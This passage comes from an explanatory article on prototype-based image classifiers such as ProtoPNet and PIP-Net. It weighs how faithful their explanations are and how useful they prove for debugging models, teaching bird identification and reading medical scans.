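PIP-Net needs the shortest lists, which Soria and colleagues attribute to its last layer, whose weights are mostly zero and never negative. List lengths vary widely around the averages. PIP-Net's standard deviation is 38, more than twice its mean, so a few photographs must need very long lists while most need fewer than 18 prototypes. ProtoPNet's figure differs from the 239 prototypes that the 2025 paper found over all bird photographs, although the two networks are about equally accurate. The geometric methods did not finish in the available time for TesNet or the Gaussian model on birds.

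The guarantee does not depend on either assumption, because it concerns only latent vectors, scores and weights. It would remain valid if the software put every box in the wrong place or illustrated every prototype with an unrelated image. In the penguin example, replacing "royal beak" with "prototype 4" would not affect the proof, but a user would then learn only that prototype 4 scored 8, the second prototype 3 and the others no more than 3. Soria and colleagues argue that latent explanations are easier to interpret than pixel-based ones because they refer to concepts people can work with. That advantage depends on both assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing yet ties prototypes directly to human concepts.

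### Scores in the network, pictures for the user

The main defence of prototype explanations is that the network uses the similarity scores to make its decision. Chen and colleagues compare their model to a scoring sheet, on which each match earns points for a class. They contrast it with attention models, where a researcher can look for images that strongly activate a filter and call them prototypes afterwards. Those prototypes play no part in the computation, so explanations based on them may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

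Rudin and colleagues add that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". On this view, a bad explanation can still be useful, because a user who sees an absurd match has good reason to reject the prediction.

Hoffmann and colleagues object that the user sees pictures, not scores, so the explanation works only if the pictures look similar to her for the same reasons that the network scores them as similar. They also require an explanation to be credible, meaning that it matches the model's internal reasoning. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues similarly object that the score has no clear meaning for users, and that a rectangular patch can contain several visual features, which encourages people to see the one they expected.

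The defence is correct about the arithmetic, but few people would want an explanation that only listed 128-number vectors and their distances, however faithfully it recorded the computation. Rudin and colleagues' argument about distrust is stronger, but it applies only to failures that users can see. Users would see no reason to distrust a misplaced box that lands on a plausible body part, or a match that depends on compression.

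### Debugging, teaching and medicine

Developers can do the most with an imperfect explanation, because they can test what it suggests. Rudin and colleagues describe a mammogram classifier with a prototype that shows text, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's ID left on some training images. A developer who suspects that the network relies on this text can erase it from an image and run the network again. If the score falls sharply, the network was using the text, whether or not the two assumptions hold in general. Elhadri and colleagues similarly report that PIP-Net learned prototypes of coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign skin lesions.

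Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Rudin and colleagues point out that deleting a prototype can leave its class with fewer prototypes than the others and bias the model against that class. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPDebug, a system in which users mark misleading prototypes and an extra loss term keeps the network from learning them again. This feedback can lower accuracy if the network relies on useful features that people find unintuitive, and careless or hostile feedback can corrupt the model. Wrong boxes add to the risk because a developer might delete a prototype that appears to match the background but actually responds to the bird, so she should test its influence before removing it.

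Teaching a novice to identify sparrows requires much more of an explanation. She will later have to identify them without the network, so the scores and weights are of no use to her. She learns from the pictures, which works only if both assumptions hold. If the box is wrong, she studies the wrong part of the bird, and if patches that are close in latent space don't look alike, she looks for a marking that played no part in the match. Even when both assumptions hold, a prototype might show a twig that is common in the training photographs of one species. A novice would also have difficulty noticing these problems. Participants in *HIVE* accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

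The user studies described earlier measured how well people judged matches or classified birds while they could see an explanation. A test of teaching would have to remove the explanations and check whether people had become better at identifying birds in new photographs. ProtoPNet has only ten prototypes per species, so an ornithologist could select the reliable ones in advance for a small group of birds, but nobody can check every match in every future photograph.

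In medicine, even an expert may be unable to recognise a false match. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this especially dangerous when doctors hope to learn something new about a disease from the network. They suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound scans could mislead a network as JPEG artefacts did. If hospitals use different machines and see different patients, such noise could correlate with a diagnosis, as compression correlated with species in their experiment.

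Image size also makes localisation harder. Elhadri and colleagues note that the usual backbones were pretrained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while clinical images have millions or billions of pixels. If software shrinks a scan of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels to fit, each pixel of the smaller image replaces about 240 original ones, and each position in a 7 by 7 feature map corresponds to a tile of roughly 430 by 570 original pixels. A small lesion could disappear before the network begins its comparison.

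In a more encouraging case, an application to ankle fractures that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, PIP-Net learned prototypes that correspond to recognised fracture types. But they add that researchers rarely evaluate prototype models with domain experts on real tasks, because this is expensive.

For a doctor, a wrong box is often more harmful than a wrong likeness. It may draw her attention away from the tissue that influenced the network, whereas if only the likeness is wrong, she can still examine the marked region and reach her own diagnosis. In the experiments with birds, cars and pets, wrong predictions needed longer lists of required prototypes on average, so a long list might help her decide which predictions to check. Researchers would first have to show that the same holds for medical scans.
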